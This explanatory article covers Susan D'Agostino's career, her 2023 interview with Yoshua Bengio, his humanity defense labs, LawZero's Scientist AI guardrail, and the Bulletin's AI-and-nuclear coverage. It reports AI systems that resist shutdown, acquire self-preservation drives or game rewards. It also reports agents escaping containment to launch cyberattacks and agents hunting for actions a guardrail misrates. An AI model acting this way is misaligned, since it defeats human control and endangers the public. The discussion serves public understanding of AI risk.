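# Susan D'Agostino's reporting and interviews on AI risk for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

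## Who Susan D'Agostino is, and what the Bulletin is

Susan D'Agostino is an American mathematician and science writer. In 2021 she became an associate editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine about man-made dangers to humanity, where she oversaw coverage of nuclear risk. She then moved to Inside Higher Ed, a news site about American colleges and universities, where she reported on technology as ChatGPT reached the classroom. Her best-known piece on artificial intelligence (AI) is an interview with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which the Bulletin ran in October 2023, after she had left its staff. In it, Bengio called for a "humanity defense organization".

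### From anthropology to mathematics

D'Agostino came to mathematics late. She dropped out of calculus in high school with a failing grade. At Bard College, she majored in anthropology, took nearly as many classes in film, and milked cows on a farm to pay for books and rent. At 25, while working full-time, she signed up for a night class in precalculus and set a goal of earning a doctorate, however long it took. She told this story in August 2021 to Allison Henrich of Seattle University, for a blog of the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). Henrich and D'Agostino's *An Interview with Science Writer Susan D'Agostino* is also her fullest account of how she sees her work.

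Getting from night classes to a doctoral program took some luck. At a conference she met James Henle, a mathematician at Smith College in Massachusetts, who arranged a fully funded year in a master's program for teachers and suggested she spend it on the undergraduate mathematics she had missed. Dartmouth College then admitted her. In *Freeing My Inner Mathematician*, D'Agostino (2020) writes affectionately about many people there, but also describes a department chair who told her, when she was pregnant in her final year, that she was no longer a serious candidate for the degree. She would have lost the fellowship and housing she lived on if she had taken leave, so she returned to the department within days of giving birth. She finished in 2003 with a dissertation in coding theory, which studies how to encode messages so that the receiver can detect and correct errors introduced in transmission.

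She then taught for nearly a decade at Southern New Hampshire University, which was at first a regional school with 2,000 students, all taught face to face. She was the first person with a mathematics doctorate the school had hired, and for some years she alone developed and taught almost all the courses for the mathematics major. She earned tenure and the university's teaching award. The school then became a large online university, which by her account had 150,000 online students and was still growing. She told Henrich that she admired its efforts to keep costs down for low-income students but did not want to teach at a place whose public identity was online.

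She left her professorship in about 2018. In May of that year, the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing, which gave her one of five $5,000 fellowships for graduate study, referred to the professorship in the past tense. In the spring of 2020, she described herself in *Episode 58* of the mathematics podcast My Favorite Theorem as "only two years into this career pivot to writing".

She has given slightly different reasons for turning to writing on different occasions. According to CASW's announcement, *2018-19 Taylor/Blakeslee Fellows bring varied backgrounds to science writing*, a medical condition that she had learned to manage drew her to science writing. On the podcast, she said that she might never write the books she had in mind if she waited. She told Henrich that she had been obsessed with writing since her teens and had taken up mathematics partly to have something to write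 about. These accounts are broadly compatible, and her master of fine arts in nonfiction lends some support to the last.

The first of those books, *How to Free Your Inner Mathematician* (Oxford University Press, 2020), includes more than 300 of D'Agostino's hand-drawn sketches. It is written for readers with a high-school education, and each short chapter introduces some mathematics, occasionally advanced, and draws a life lesson from it. In 2023 the book won the MAA's Euler Book Prize, a $2,000 award for books that improve the public's view of mathematics. In her response, printed with the citation in MAA's *Euler Book Prize* (2023), D'Agostino said she had wanted to share strange and lovely mathematics in plain English, with sketches in place of equations and jargon. She also said that curiosity and persistence matter more in mathematics than innate talent.

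### The Bulletin and its subject

D'Agostino joined the Bulletin in February 2021. In the Bulletin's announcement, *Susan D'Agostino joins the Bulletin* (2021), editor-in-chief John Mecklin cited her experience talking with top experts in many scientific fields. She was still studying part-time for a master's in science writing at Johns Hopkins University. When she completed it that September, the Bulletin's *Bulletin's Susan D'Agostino earns MA in science writing* (2021) described her responsibility as "overseeing nuclear risk coverage".

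University of Chicago scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, founded the Bulletin in 1945, soon after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They wanted their fellow scientists to understand politics, and the American public to understand what nuclear energy could do in war. They also expected the bomb to be the first of many dangers from science. Today the Bulletin is a nonprofit with a free website and a magazine published every two months, both for readers without technical training. It covers nuclear weapons, climate change and what it calls disruptive technologies, including AI. Many people know it only for the Doomsday Clock, which it sets each year to symbolize how close humanity is to destroying itself.

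Four terms come up again and again where this subject meets AI.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In such a collapse, people survive but can never recover, for instance because civilization has fallen and nobody can rebuild it. A war that killed hundreds of millions would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could eventually rebuild. Many writers use "existential" more loosely. Henrich, for example, refers to "existential threats such as nuclear risk and climate change", though people dispute whether either could wipe out humanity.

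Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It happens when a system keeps pursuing a goal people don't want and their attempts to change the system or switch it off fail. The system doesn't have to be conscious or hate anyone. Loss of control differs from misuse, where the system does exactly what its user asks and the user is the danger. Not every loss of control threatens humanity. A runaway trading program, for example, might cost a bank a fortune but do no wider harm. The existential worry is about systems capable enough to resist everyone at once.

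A dual-use technology serves both helpful and harmful ends. Uranium enrichment is the classic nuclear example. The centrifuges that produce fuel for power stations can also produce material for a bomb if an operator keeps enriching, so inspectors have to watch what a plant does as well as what it is for. AI raises the same difficulty, since a program that finds security flaws in software is useful both to the company that wants to repair them and to the thief who wants to get in.

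Generative AI is AI that produces text, images or code on request. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a familiar example. The language model behind this kind of chatbot learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. Older AI products mostly sorted or labeled things, such as suspicious patches on a medical scan. The term "generative AI" describes a kind of product, whether or not it is dangerous. A teacher worried about ChatGPT essays and a scientist worried about extinction may both say "AI risk" but mean very different things, and D'Agostino has interviewed people with both sorts of worry.

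### Inside Higher Ed and after

D'Agostino took on the technology beat in her next job, at Inside Higher Ed. Talking Biz News' *D'Agostino joins Inside Higher Ed as tech and innovation reporter*, an undated notice on a business journalism site, gives her previous post as "associate editor and writer" at the Bulletin. She was still at the Bulletin on September 6, 2021, and had changed jobs by March 30, 2023, when Columbia Journalism School (2023) introduced her as the technology reporter at Inside Higher Ed. She probably moved well before that second date, because by then she had already written there about college in the metaverse (shared virtual worlds), how AI was changing college writing, and setting assignments in the age of ChatGPT. Her title at the Bulletin was associate editor throughout, and neither the Bulletin's own notices nor the report of her move calls her a technology editor.

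Columbia's announcement concerned a Spencer Education Journalism Fellowship, which pays reporters to spend an academic year on a substantial piece of work about education. D'Agostino was one of four fellows for 2023–24. She received a $43,000 stipend and worked from her home in New Hampshire on a project about the rapid spread of AI in American university life, including its possible risks and benefits for students and society. Her October 2023 interview with Bengio about human survival therefore came in a year when AI was her main subject, although her fellowship focused on universities.

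She had also freelanced for Quanta, an online magazine about mathematics and science, since January 2020. Her author page, Quanta Magazine's *Susan D'Agostino*, lists six pieces up to January 2021, the month before she started at the Bulletin. It then lists two interviews with AI pioneers, from October 2023 and December 2024.

By March 2026, when Bryn Mawr, a college in Pennsylvania, hosted her for a public reading, D'Agostino was a columnist for Inside Higher Ed, writing The Public Scholar. The most recent evidence suggests she still is. In *Math Saved My Life, Again, When I Got Cancer*, a column of November 2, D'Agostino (2026) calls herself a mathematician who works full-time as a writer, and says she is working on a book titled *How Math Will Save Your Life*. Some biographies are out of date, including *Susan DAgostino*, an author page on the travel and curiosities site Atlas Obscura,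 which still lists her as an associate editor at the Bulletin.

### Explaining technical subjects

Henrich asked how someone trained in pure mathematics had learned enough to write about nuclear weapons and climate change. D'Agostino replied that she had learned to do research at Dartmouth and to tell stories and edit at Johns Hopkins, and that Mecklin had assured her that journalists learn by doing. Every few weeks she took up a large new topic, read the peer-reviewed papers and talked to the people who wrote them. She said that turning scientific papers, with their detail, jargon and passive voice, into "accessible, lively prose" was a daily challenge. She placed herself "in the space between hardcore scientists and smart, curious nonexperts".

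She described her job as writing her own stories and editing articles by scholars so that a wide readership could follow them. Some of her work at the Bulletin therefore appeared under other people's names, and those articles express their authors' views, which she may or may not have shared. The people she spoke to could be sources for her stories or write articles themselves. She told Henrich that she relished chances to bring in more women and underrepresented scientists as both sources and authors.

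Interviews need similar care. Seven of the eight pieces on her Quanta page are in question-and-answer form, including ones with Donald Knuth, a founder of the study of algorithms, and Vinton Cerf, who helped create the internet. The interviewer picks the person, chooses the questions and writes the introduction, all of which shape what readers learn, but the claims are those of the person answering. A good question may even press a view that the interviewer does not hold. D'Agostino's own estimate of the danger from AI therefore can't be inferred from the answers of the scientists she has interviewed.

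She does have stated views on how to talk about risk in general. She told Henrich that she found deep meaning in public science journalism at a time of vaccine hesitancy, climate change denial and "questionable uses of statistics", and her November 2026 column gives an example of the last. After an abnormal screening mammogram, she asked for an earlier follow-up appointment, and a medical assistant reassured her that nine out of ten women with such a result have nothing to worry about. D'Agostino writes that the figure was correct but didn't apply to her. It describes women about whom nothing is known except the abnormal screen, whereas her scans also showed a pattern of tiny calcium deposits characteristic of an early cancer, and she had symptoms.

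The assistant had quoted P(cancer | abnormal screen), the chance of cancer given an abnormal screen, when the relevant quantity was P(cancer | abnormal screen, pattern, symptoms). Each new piece of evidence, as D'Agostino puts it, narrows the group a patient belongs to, and the chance of cancer can be very different in the narrower group. To use invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 women have abnormal screens and 100 of them have cancer. Suppose also that the pattern and the symptoms occur together in 60 of those 100 women and in 30 of the 900 without cancer. The chance of cancer is 10 percent for a woman picked at random from the thousand, but 60 in 90, or about 67 percent, for one of the 90 who have both the pattern and the symptoms.

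The radiologist who read her next scan erred in a different way. He told her there was a 50 percent chance of cancer, but the category he had assigned, 4C on the standard scale for breast imaging, means a likelihood above 50 percent but below 95. When she replied that her first scan put her nearer the top of that range, he would say only, "Well, at least 50 percent". D'Agostino compares this to a trick from Darrell Huff's *How to Lie With Statistics*, in which the speaker reports whichever end of an unwelcome range is easier to hear. The biopsy confirmed a cancer, caught early. When the doctor called with a treatment plan, she asked him for accurate statistics, and technical terms where he needed them, "with neither sugarcoating nor undue alarm".

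## The 2023 interview with Yoshua Bengio

Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind ChatGPT and most other modern AI. He spent most of his career making AI more capable, but in 2023 he became alarmed about where that work was leading. By the time D'Agostino's interview came out that October, he had signed two public warnings, testified to the U.S. Senate, and published a plan for defending humanity if regulation failed.

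The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio* covers attention-grabbing AI headlines, taboos among AI researchers, and why top researchers disagree about the risks to humanity. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported some of Bengio's answers in *Yoshua Bengio fears catastrophic AI risks, calls for 'defense of humanity' organization*. He told D'Agostino that AI might develop faster than governments could regulate it, that an organization to defend humanity could help, and that a few companies might gain economic dominance and perhaps political control. Bengio explains his reasoning more fully in his own writing from 2023.

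### Headlines, taboos and disagreement

A BBC web page had already misrepresented Bengio on May 31, 2023, with a headline saying that he "feels 'lost' over life's work". In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a blog post from that summer, he denies ever saying so. He had told the BBC that the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking, for people who are inside", and meant that he was reconsidering whether the race toward human-level AI fitted his values. The headline presented his doubt about the direction of the field as a personal low mood, which is much easier to dismiss.

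The post also helps explain why researchers avoid the subject. Most of them want to believe that their work does good, and taking catastrophe seriously puts that belief in question. Bengio had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which warns about losing control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but carried on as before, "somehow looking the other way". In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said he had known of such arguments for more than a decade, partly through his student David Krueger. He credits his change of mind to love for his children. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, quotes him on this avoidance in general: "We don't even allow certain thoughts to arise".

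People on either side can dismiss the other's views as psychological, however. Wiblin noted that skeptics attribute worries like his and Bengio's to too much science fiction, an explanation he finds unpersuasive. Bengio agreed that worried people have to answer the opposing arguments one by one. In 2023, Bengio had said that his own biases might mislead him too.

The three Turing winners disagreed more about AI's dangers than about its timing. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told the Senate that all three now thought human-level AI was plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. Hinton thought researchers probably had all the necessary ingredients, while LeCun and Bengio thought some aspects of reasoning were still missing. The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is* describes an argument on Facebook that October, in which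 LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, dismissed doomsday threats as imaginary. He also thought open-source collaboration could keep AI under control.

Bengio thinks statistics can't settle the matter because nobody has any experience of machines smarter than people. He recommends weighing every view that fits the facts, including those one dislikes. He also distinguishes caution in science from caution in decisions, using the example of the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard in 1939. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10 percent and thought it conservative to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it conservative to assume that it would happen and prepare.

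### Shorter estimates and greater dangers

Bengio had once thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. In the blog post he estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more. GPT-4 then showed progress in reasoning, though he suspected that OpenAI had changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He had also been working for two years on his own method, which might close the remaining gap. He told the Senate that the shorter estimates worried him most, because governments and scientists would probably need more than five years to prepare.

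Bengio adopts Hinton's argument that digital machines can share what they learn with one another far faster than people can. Human speech carries about 39 bits a second, so a machine that learned only as well as a person would soon know far more.

Some of the dangers Bengio described don't require superhuman AI. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, he said that an AI able to design a lethal, highly transmissible virus would be very dangerous even if it were bad at everything else. In his Senate testimony, he said that a system that has learned molecular biology can design medicines, or a weapon if a bad actor asks for one. An autonomous system might also order DNA online and hire people who don't know what they are helping to make. He also worried about military uses, because people tend to follow a computer's recommendation. If the system were subtly wrong during a nuclear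 threat, the results could be grave. The testimony links to a Bulletin article on AI and nuclear escalation, published the same month.

Bengio uses nuclear weapons both as a measure of the harm AI could do and as a precedent for cooperation. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, he recalls that fear of nuclear war led countries to negotiate over arms control, and hopes that fear of AI will do the same. But those negotiations followed the destruction of two cities, and, as a 2024 *University Affairs* headline puts it, "We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima". In his 2026 conversation with Wiblin, he describes the same difficulty by comparing AI with climate change, saying that people who look out of the window and see neither a climate catastrophe nor killer robots worry about something else.

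### Regulation to buy time

Bengio told D'Agostino that regulation could lower the probability of catastrophe or, equivalently, "push back the time when something really bad is going to happen". It might also limit the damage. The first two are equivalent because a lower yearly chance of catastrophe means a longer average wait. If, for illustration, the chance is 2 percent every year, the average wait is 50 years and the chance of a catastrophe within a decade is about 18 percent. Rules that halve the yearly chance double the average wait to 100 years and cut the ten-year figure to just under 10 percent. Over several centuries a catastrophe remains likely at either rate, so the delay is most valuable if people use it to find a more lasting solution.

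He had given the Senate a long list of rules. It starts from four conditions for major harm: who has access to a powerful AI, whether its goals match what people want, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. An AI that controls weapons can do more damage than one that controls a building's heating, even if both are equally clever. Governments could act on each condition. Bengio wanted:

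- licenses for people and companies with access to highly capable systems, and registration of any system trained with more than a set amount of computing power;
- independent audits, with criminal penalties for developing or releasing systems with dangerous capabilities;
- strict limits or bans on methods known to produce unplanned goals, until developers have clear evidence of safety;
- limits on what capable systems can do online, and social media accounts tied to people who have shown identification in person.

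He also wanted a treaty and a United Nations agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs. Trade barriers would press reluctant countries to meet minimum standards. A week after the hearing, Bengio told a U.S. advisory committee on AI that the first step should be talks with China (*NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, 2023).

Bengio acknowledged that if licensing allowed only a few companies to work on the most powerful systems, those companies would become even more powerful. To counter this, he proposed requiring a substantial fraction of the license holders to spread the benefits, through public funding or a commitment to global public goods.

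### The humanity defense organization

In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, Bengio asks whether humanity should have a "plan B" in case regulation isn't foolproof. His *Journal of Democracy* essay, published the month before the interview, describes the design as a multilateral network of research labs under an umbrella organization. The "humanity defense organization" in the interview's title is almost certainly the same idea.

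Bengio expects regulation to leave gaps. Some countries will have weak rules, companies and armies will cut corners to keep up with rivals, and terrorists will ignore the law. Even good rules may come too late, since nobody yet knows how best to measure the danger. Any of these gaps could allow a rogue AI, his term for a powerful AI that pursues harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended it to. The term covers both a terrorist's AI weapon and a well-meant system that resists being switched off.

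Bengio reasons that people facing an opponent smarter than any person will need help that is also smarter than any person. The labs would develop defensive AI to counter, for instance, millions of coordinated computer viruses or large numbers of online personas, each designed to persuade a particular person. They would also have to learn how to keep the defensive systems from going rogue, which nobody currently knows how to guarantee. National security agencies would help identify threats and put the defenses in place.

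Much of this research would be secret, because a rogue AI could read anything on the internet, including a description of the defenses against it. Bengio also expects the makers of a rogue AI to rely on the latest published research, so labs that kept their advances secret could stay ahead.

The network is meant to avoid a single point of failure, meaning one part whose breakdown brings down everything. Labs in several democracies would share their results. If one country turned authoritarian, or one lab created a rogue AI by accident, the others would have systems at least as strong to oppose it. The labs would be independent, because a single authority over all of them would be a single point of failure. Governments would provide most of the money, but by joint agreement, so that none could turn its lab to military or economic ends. Bengio prefers nonprofits because investors would push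 for market share and discourage sharing. The labs would pass on discoveries with safe uses, in medicine for example, to other researchers and industry.

This arrangement makes an accident more likely but easier to survive. If each lab had a 1 percent chance of creating a rogue AI, again an invented figure, ten independent labs would have nearly a 10 percent chance of creating at least one. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether several good AIs can stop a bad one of equal strength. They might be able to stop a computer virus, but a pathogen that is already spreading could be much harder to stop.

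### Objections to the plan

The proposal found some sympathy in the Senate. According to the U.S. Senate record, one senator at the July hearing called for an agency that would invest in countermeasures against out-of-control AI as well as write rules. Bengio now favors a coalition of governments that would build advanced AI together. Wiblin objected that 10 or 20 governments could join forces to oppress everyone else, or that one member could seize control, and he noted that a company at least has no army. Bengio replied that the members should start as democracies, with a clear treaty and ways of verifying compliance, and that a group could withstand one bad member. He compared this to the hopes of the UN's founders, but conceded that the sharing of power they wanted may never have been effective. He considers the coalition a good plan but doesn't claim that it is guaranteed to work.

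The labs might also speed up the race they are supposed to make safer, because they would have to work at the frontier to surpass a rogue AI built on the latest research. According to Goldman, Bengio says that OpenAI and Anthropic also believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good. His answer in 2023 was that the proposed labs would not seek profits, would keep capability advances secret, and would operate under rules against seeking dominance. These measures address commercial pressure better than the suspicion of governments outside the coalition, which would see their rivals running classified AI labs alongside security services and might not believe the stated mission. Early talks with China would help only if they succeeded.

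LeCun objects that the risk is overstated, in which case much of this effort would be wasted. Bengio replies that there is no clear evidence against the extreme risks either, and that the stakes justify precaution. This is a good argument for research, which takes few resources compared with the possible loss. It is weaker as support for his claim that even "the tiniest probability" of a major catastrophe is unacceptable, because his own labs could not meet that standard. Wiblin, who shares his concern, said he would accept slightly more risk than Bengio because AI could also reduce other dangers.

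The subjects the Bulletin lists for D'Agostino's interview concern researchers more than the organization in the interview's title. They suit general readers, who can't judge the technical case themselves and need to understand why experts disagree. They also suited Bengio, who is unusually candid about his motives. But neither the Bulletin's summary nor The Decoder's report raises the questions of who would command the labs and whether those labs would intensify the race.

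### LawZero and the Scientist AI

The network of labs Bengio proposed does not exist, but he has built something like one of them. He launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $30 million, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*. Its early backers included the Gates Foundation. Canada and Germany have since provided CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LawZero is independent and has money from two governments, as he wanted in 2023, but it is still only one lab, without the equally strong partners his original plan depended on.

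Its main project, the Scientist AI, is an attempt to build an honest model with no goals of its own. Companies now train language models first to imitate human writing and then to give answers that people like. Bengio told Wiblin that both stages can produce goals nobody chose. Imitation can pass on human drives such as self-preservation, and rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score by unwanted means.

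He would instead train a model to estimate whether statements are true. Engineers would label most of its training text as things somebody said, and a small part, such as computer-checked proofs, as facts. The model would infer the facts that best explained all the text. If many people wrote that the Earth was flat, it would have to explain why they wrote that, and a shared false belief would fit the rest of the evidence better than a flat Earth. Users could ask whether a statement was true and get a probability, whereas a current model might only imitate what a person would say.

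This predictor could also act as a guardrail on other AI systems. Before an AI agent took an action, the guardrail would estimate the probability of harm given the action and its context, P(harm | action, context), and block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold society had chosen. A clever agent might search for harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly rated as safe. Bengio answers that the predictor would also estimate how reliable its predictions were and reject actions it couldn't assess reliably.

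Bengio's plan has become more ambitious. In an earlier interview with Global News, he described a system that would only answer questions, leaving every moral decision to a person. He now also wants to turn the predictor into an agent by asking it which actions would achieve a user's goal without causing harm. He says the same mathematics can provide safety guarantees for the agent. But when he spoke to Wiblin, he had not yet released the mathematics, and the decisive experiments had not been done. LawZero planned to train small models from scratch and to adapt larger existing ones, though the adapted models would not have the guarantee.

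### Bengio's views in 2026

In January 2026, Bengio told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin". In September he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms, in an interview published by RTL Today as *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). He had grown more confident that safe AI is technically possible, but much more worried about what companies were building in the meantime. He told Wiblin that, with a technical answer to loss of control in sight, the next biggest risk was dictatorship through AI.

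Bengio addressed the UN Security Council on September 23, after a series of incidents in which, he said, companies' AI agents had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he again called for licensing. He said developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe both to train and to release, and should carry liability insurance. He rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice.

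In an October essay for the news site Transformer, Bengio (2026) wrote that he did not expect sufficient AI regulation in time. He recalled the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US offer to place the atomic bomb under international control, which failed because neither side would leave the race first. He asked researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies and join efforts like his.

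## How the Bulletin sets AI beside nuclear weapons

Most of D'Agostino's known work for the Bulletin is about nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. Other writers have made most of the magazine's case for treating AI alongside nuclear weapons, and they disagree about how far the comparison applies.

### D'Agostino's nuclear pieces

*Strange animal-nuclear tales* (D'Agostino and Gaulkin, 2021) collects 23 short stories about animals and nuclear technology, several of which involve warning systems or defenses. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, someone mistook a black bear outside the fence of a US Air Force base for a Soviet saboteur, and officials considered starting a nuclear war. Squirrels in Montana tunneled under the fences of a missile base and set off its intruder alarms. A bird over Maryland brought down a Navy aircraft built to survive a nuclear attack.

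It's a light piece, with about a sentence per animal. But the bear story follows the same pattern as many of the Bulletin's later warnings about AI, in which people who are already frightened guess wrongly at the cause of something harmless. One entry wrongly dates a British plan to use live chickens in nuclear landmines to World War II, though Britain didn't test a nuclear weapon until 1952. A reader questioned the date in the comments.

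D'Agostino also wrote an opinion piece that the Bulletin files under the Doomsday Clock. Another of her articles appears under both climate change and nuclear weapons. One interview carries the Bulletin's labels for AI, climate change, disruptive technologies, nuclear risk and nuclear weapons. The Bulletin applies these labels even to subjects an interview touches on briefly, so they don't show how much of it concerns AI. Her interview with Bengio is her only other piece known to carry the AI label. She doesn't appear to have written an article of her own for the magazine about AI or how to govern it.

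### Other writers on AI

AI became a major subject for the Bulletin in 2023. The editor Sara Goudarzi wrote in her review of that year's coverage of disruptive technologies that AI had filled a large share of the Bulletin's website.

In an article in June 2023, the defense expert Ian J. Stewart argued that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) might be a poor model for regulating AI. According to the Bulletin's newsletter of June 12, he accepted that both AI and nuclear weapons could destroy the world, but thought it much less clear how AI would do it. He therefore doubted that the same tools would work. In another article that month, the philosopher Nate Sharadin drew more on the nuclear tradition. He argued that most AI research should stay unpublished, because dual-use technologies with weapons applications need limits on openness. In August, two writers from the Future of Life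 Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, wrote in the Bulletin that AI's mixture of military and civilian uses makes it more likely that biological, chemical and nuclear technologies will also have both kinds of use.

The magazine's September 2023 issue, *The hype, peril, and promise of artificial intelligence*, was less grim. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the introduction for Mecklin, the editor-in-chief. That month the Bulletin also ran an article by two professors who told readers to be more scared of humans than of AI. They thought AI could help reduce other risks. Two nuclear experts argued in the Bulletin that AI might offer advantages in producing nuclear material if used responsibly.

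In October 2025, the Bulletin launched The AI Power Trip, a year-long series on how the people and organizations that develop AI are gaining control of governance, information, energy and the military-industrial complex. The Future of Life Institute, which has a strong position on AI, funded the series, but that doesn't show that it influenced any article. The series is only loosely related to the comparison with nuclear weapons, because a company can gain too much power through AI that works as intended.

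By December 2025, Mecklin was singling out AI as a notable part of the Bulletin's coverage. In July 2026, he moderated a panel on AI in nuclear weapon systems that included Jason Pruet of OpenAI and Daryl Kimball. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes AI as entering an already volatile nuclear landscape.

### AI and the Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin created the Doomsday Clock in 1947. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board sets the time each year after consulting a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. On January 27, 2026, the board moved the Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), the board blames a failure of leadership, saying that governments have become more aggressive and nationalistic while cooperation on nuclear weapons, climate change,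 biotechnology and AI breaks down.

The board sets the time by judgment and doesn't say how many of the four seconds are due to AI. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, attributes the move to fear of AI in nuclear decision-making. That overstates AI's part, since the board writes at length about three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers, the coming expiry of the last major US–Russian arms treaty, record carbon dioxide levels and the possible creation of "mirror" bacteria, which living things might have no defense against.

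In the statement, the board treats AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. AI could help people design new pathogens, and it could flood public debate with falsehoods, making it harder for societies to deal with nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. The board also worries that the United States, Russia and China are building AI into their armed forces. It wants the three countries to discuss guidelines, especially for nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give orders.

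The board explains this last worry in the Bulletin's accompanying *Disruptive technologies* (2026). The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might conceivably become part of the systems that support the decision. The board replies that a human in the loop may not be enough if that person depends too heavily on a black box, a system whose workings the user can't inspect.

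Neither text discusses loss of control, the danger for which Bengio wanted a humanity defense organization. The omission matters because the Bulletin says all its subjects are connected by the belief that "because humans created them, we can control them". This is reasonable for warheads, which do nothing unless somebody launches them. For AI, it assumes that humans can stay in control, and whether they can is the question that most worries Bengio.

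### Does AI make nuclear war more likely?

People who mention AI and nuclear weapons together may mean that AI is a similar kind of danger, or that AI makes nuclear war more likely. Either can be true without the other. An engineered virus could kill as many people as a nuclear war without changing the chance of one, and a faulty radar could start a nuclear war without being dangerous in itself.

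The Bulletin's fullest recent case that AI makes nuclear war more likely is *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), by psychologist Paul Slovic and Stanford University security scholar Herbert Lin. They argue that existing AI could start a nuclear war without launching a weapon or even recommending a strike, by giving leaders more information than they can digest, some of it false or lacking context, when their judgment is already poor.

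They start from psychic numbing, the tendency of people's concern not to keep pace with the number of victims. In a survey experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would end the fighting sooner and spare American troops. Support for the strike was 31.6 percent among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 percent among those told it would kill 2 million.

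The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 percent. About 35 percent thus chose the smaller strike, which looked better next to the larger one. Slovic and Lin connect this result to a Pentagon review intended to give the president "more options" for using nuclear weapons. If a worse alternative makes a nuclear strike more attractive, a longer list of options could make nuclear use more likely even if each option is described accurately.

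The experiment shows a human weakness that AI might aggravate, but because it involved no AI, it can't measure how much. Slovic and Lin read the fall to 5.1 percent as a sign that comparison can reduce numbing. A simpler explanation is that if both strikes would end the war equally well, anyone willing to use a nuclear weapon has a reason to choose the one that kills fewer people, however little they feel about either number. The first result is harder to explain away, although the survey participants, unlike a president, had no advisers.

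AI mostly adds speed and volume. In one of their hypothetical cases, an AI system correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official takes this as possible preparation for something worse. A more accurate model wouldn't help, because the mistake lies in the interpretation, as it did with the bear. In March 2026, Lin had set out three longer scenarios in the Bulletin, involving Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) argues that such a case has already occurred, and that the technology industry is too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice.

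Much of the AI Frontiers commentary's argument is compatible with Slovic and Lin's, though its title suggests flat disagreement with the Bulletin. The commentary rejects the idea that governments will let machines decide on a launch, partly because an enemy could manipulate the data an AI system receives and nobody has data from a nuclear war on which to train it. US law also calls for a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 to keep launch decisions away from AI. Leaders who wouldn't let a machine choose a Supreme Court justice are unlikely to give up the gravest decision they could face, and autocrats are even less willing to share power. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none that concerned nuclear decisions.

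The commentary is also skeptical of simulations in which language models play national leaders. In one widely reported study, from King's College London, models used nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. But *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes simulated crises in which stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage were more common than all-out exchanges. Limited nuclear use would still be a catastrophe, but these simulations test what models do with authority that no government is known to have given them.

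AI Frontiers nevertheless concludes that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war. An arms race in AI makes governments feel less secure, deepfakes and faulty analysis mislead them, and AI-guided weapons give them less time to think. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and choose a response. Hypersonic gliders that maneuver around sensors could cut that to under ten minutes. The commentary therefore recommends limits on such weapons and dismisses "purely symbolic measures" to keep AI away from nuclear weapons.

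The main disagreement is about what happens before a leader decides. AI Frontiers doubts that leaders would follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. Slovic and Lin's argument doesn't depend on leaders doing so, because the machine has already helped shape what leaders believe is happening. The remark from Strategic Command also makes it harder to claim that AI has no role in nuclear decisions. A ban on machines launching nuclear weapons is worth having, but it wouldn't cover the software that sorts the warnings.

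### Is AI like a nuclear weapon?

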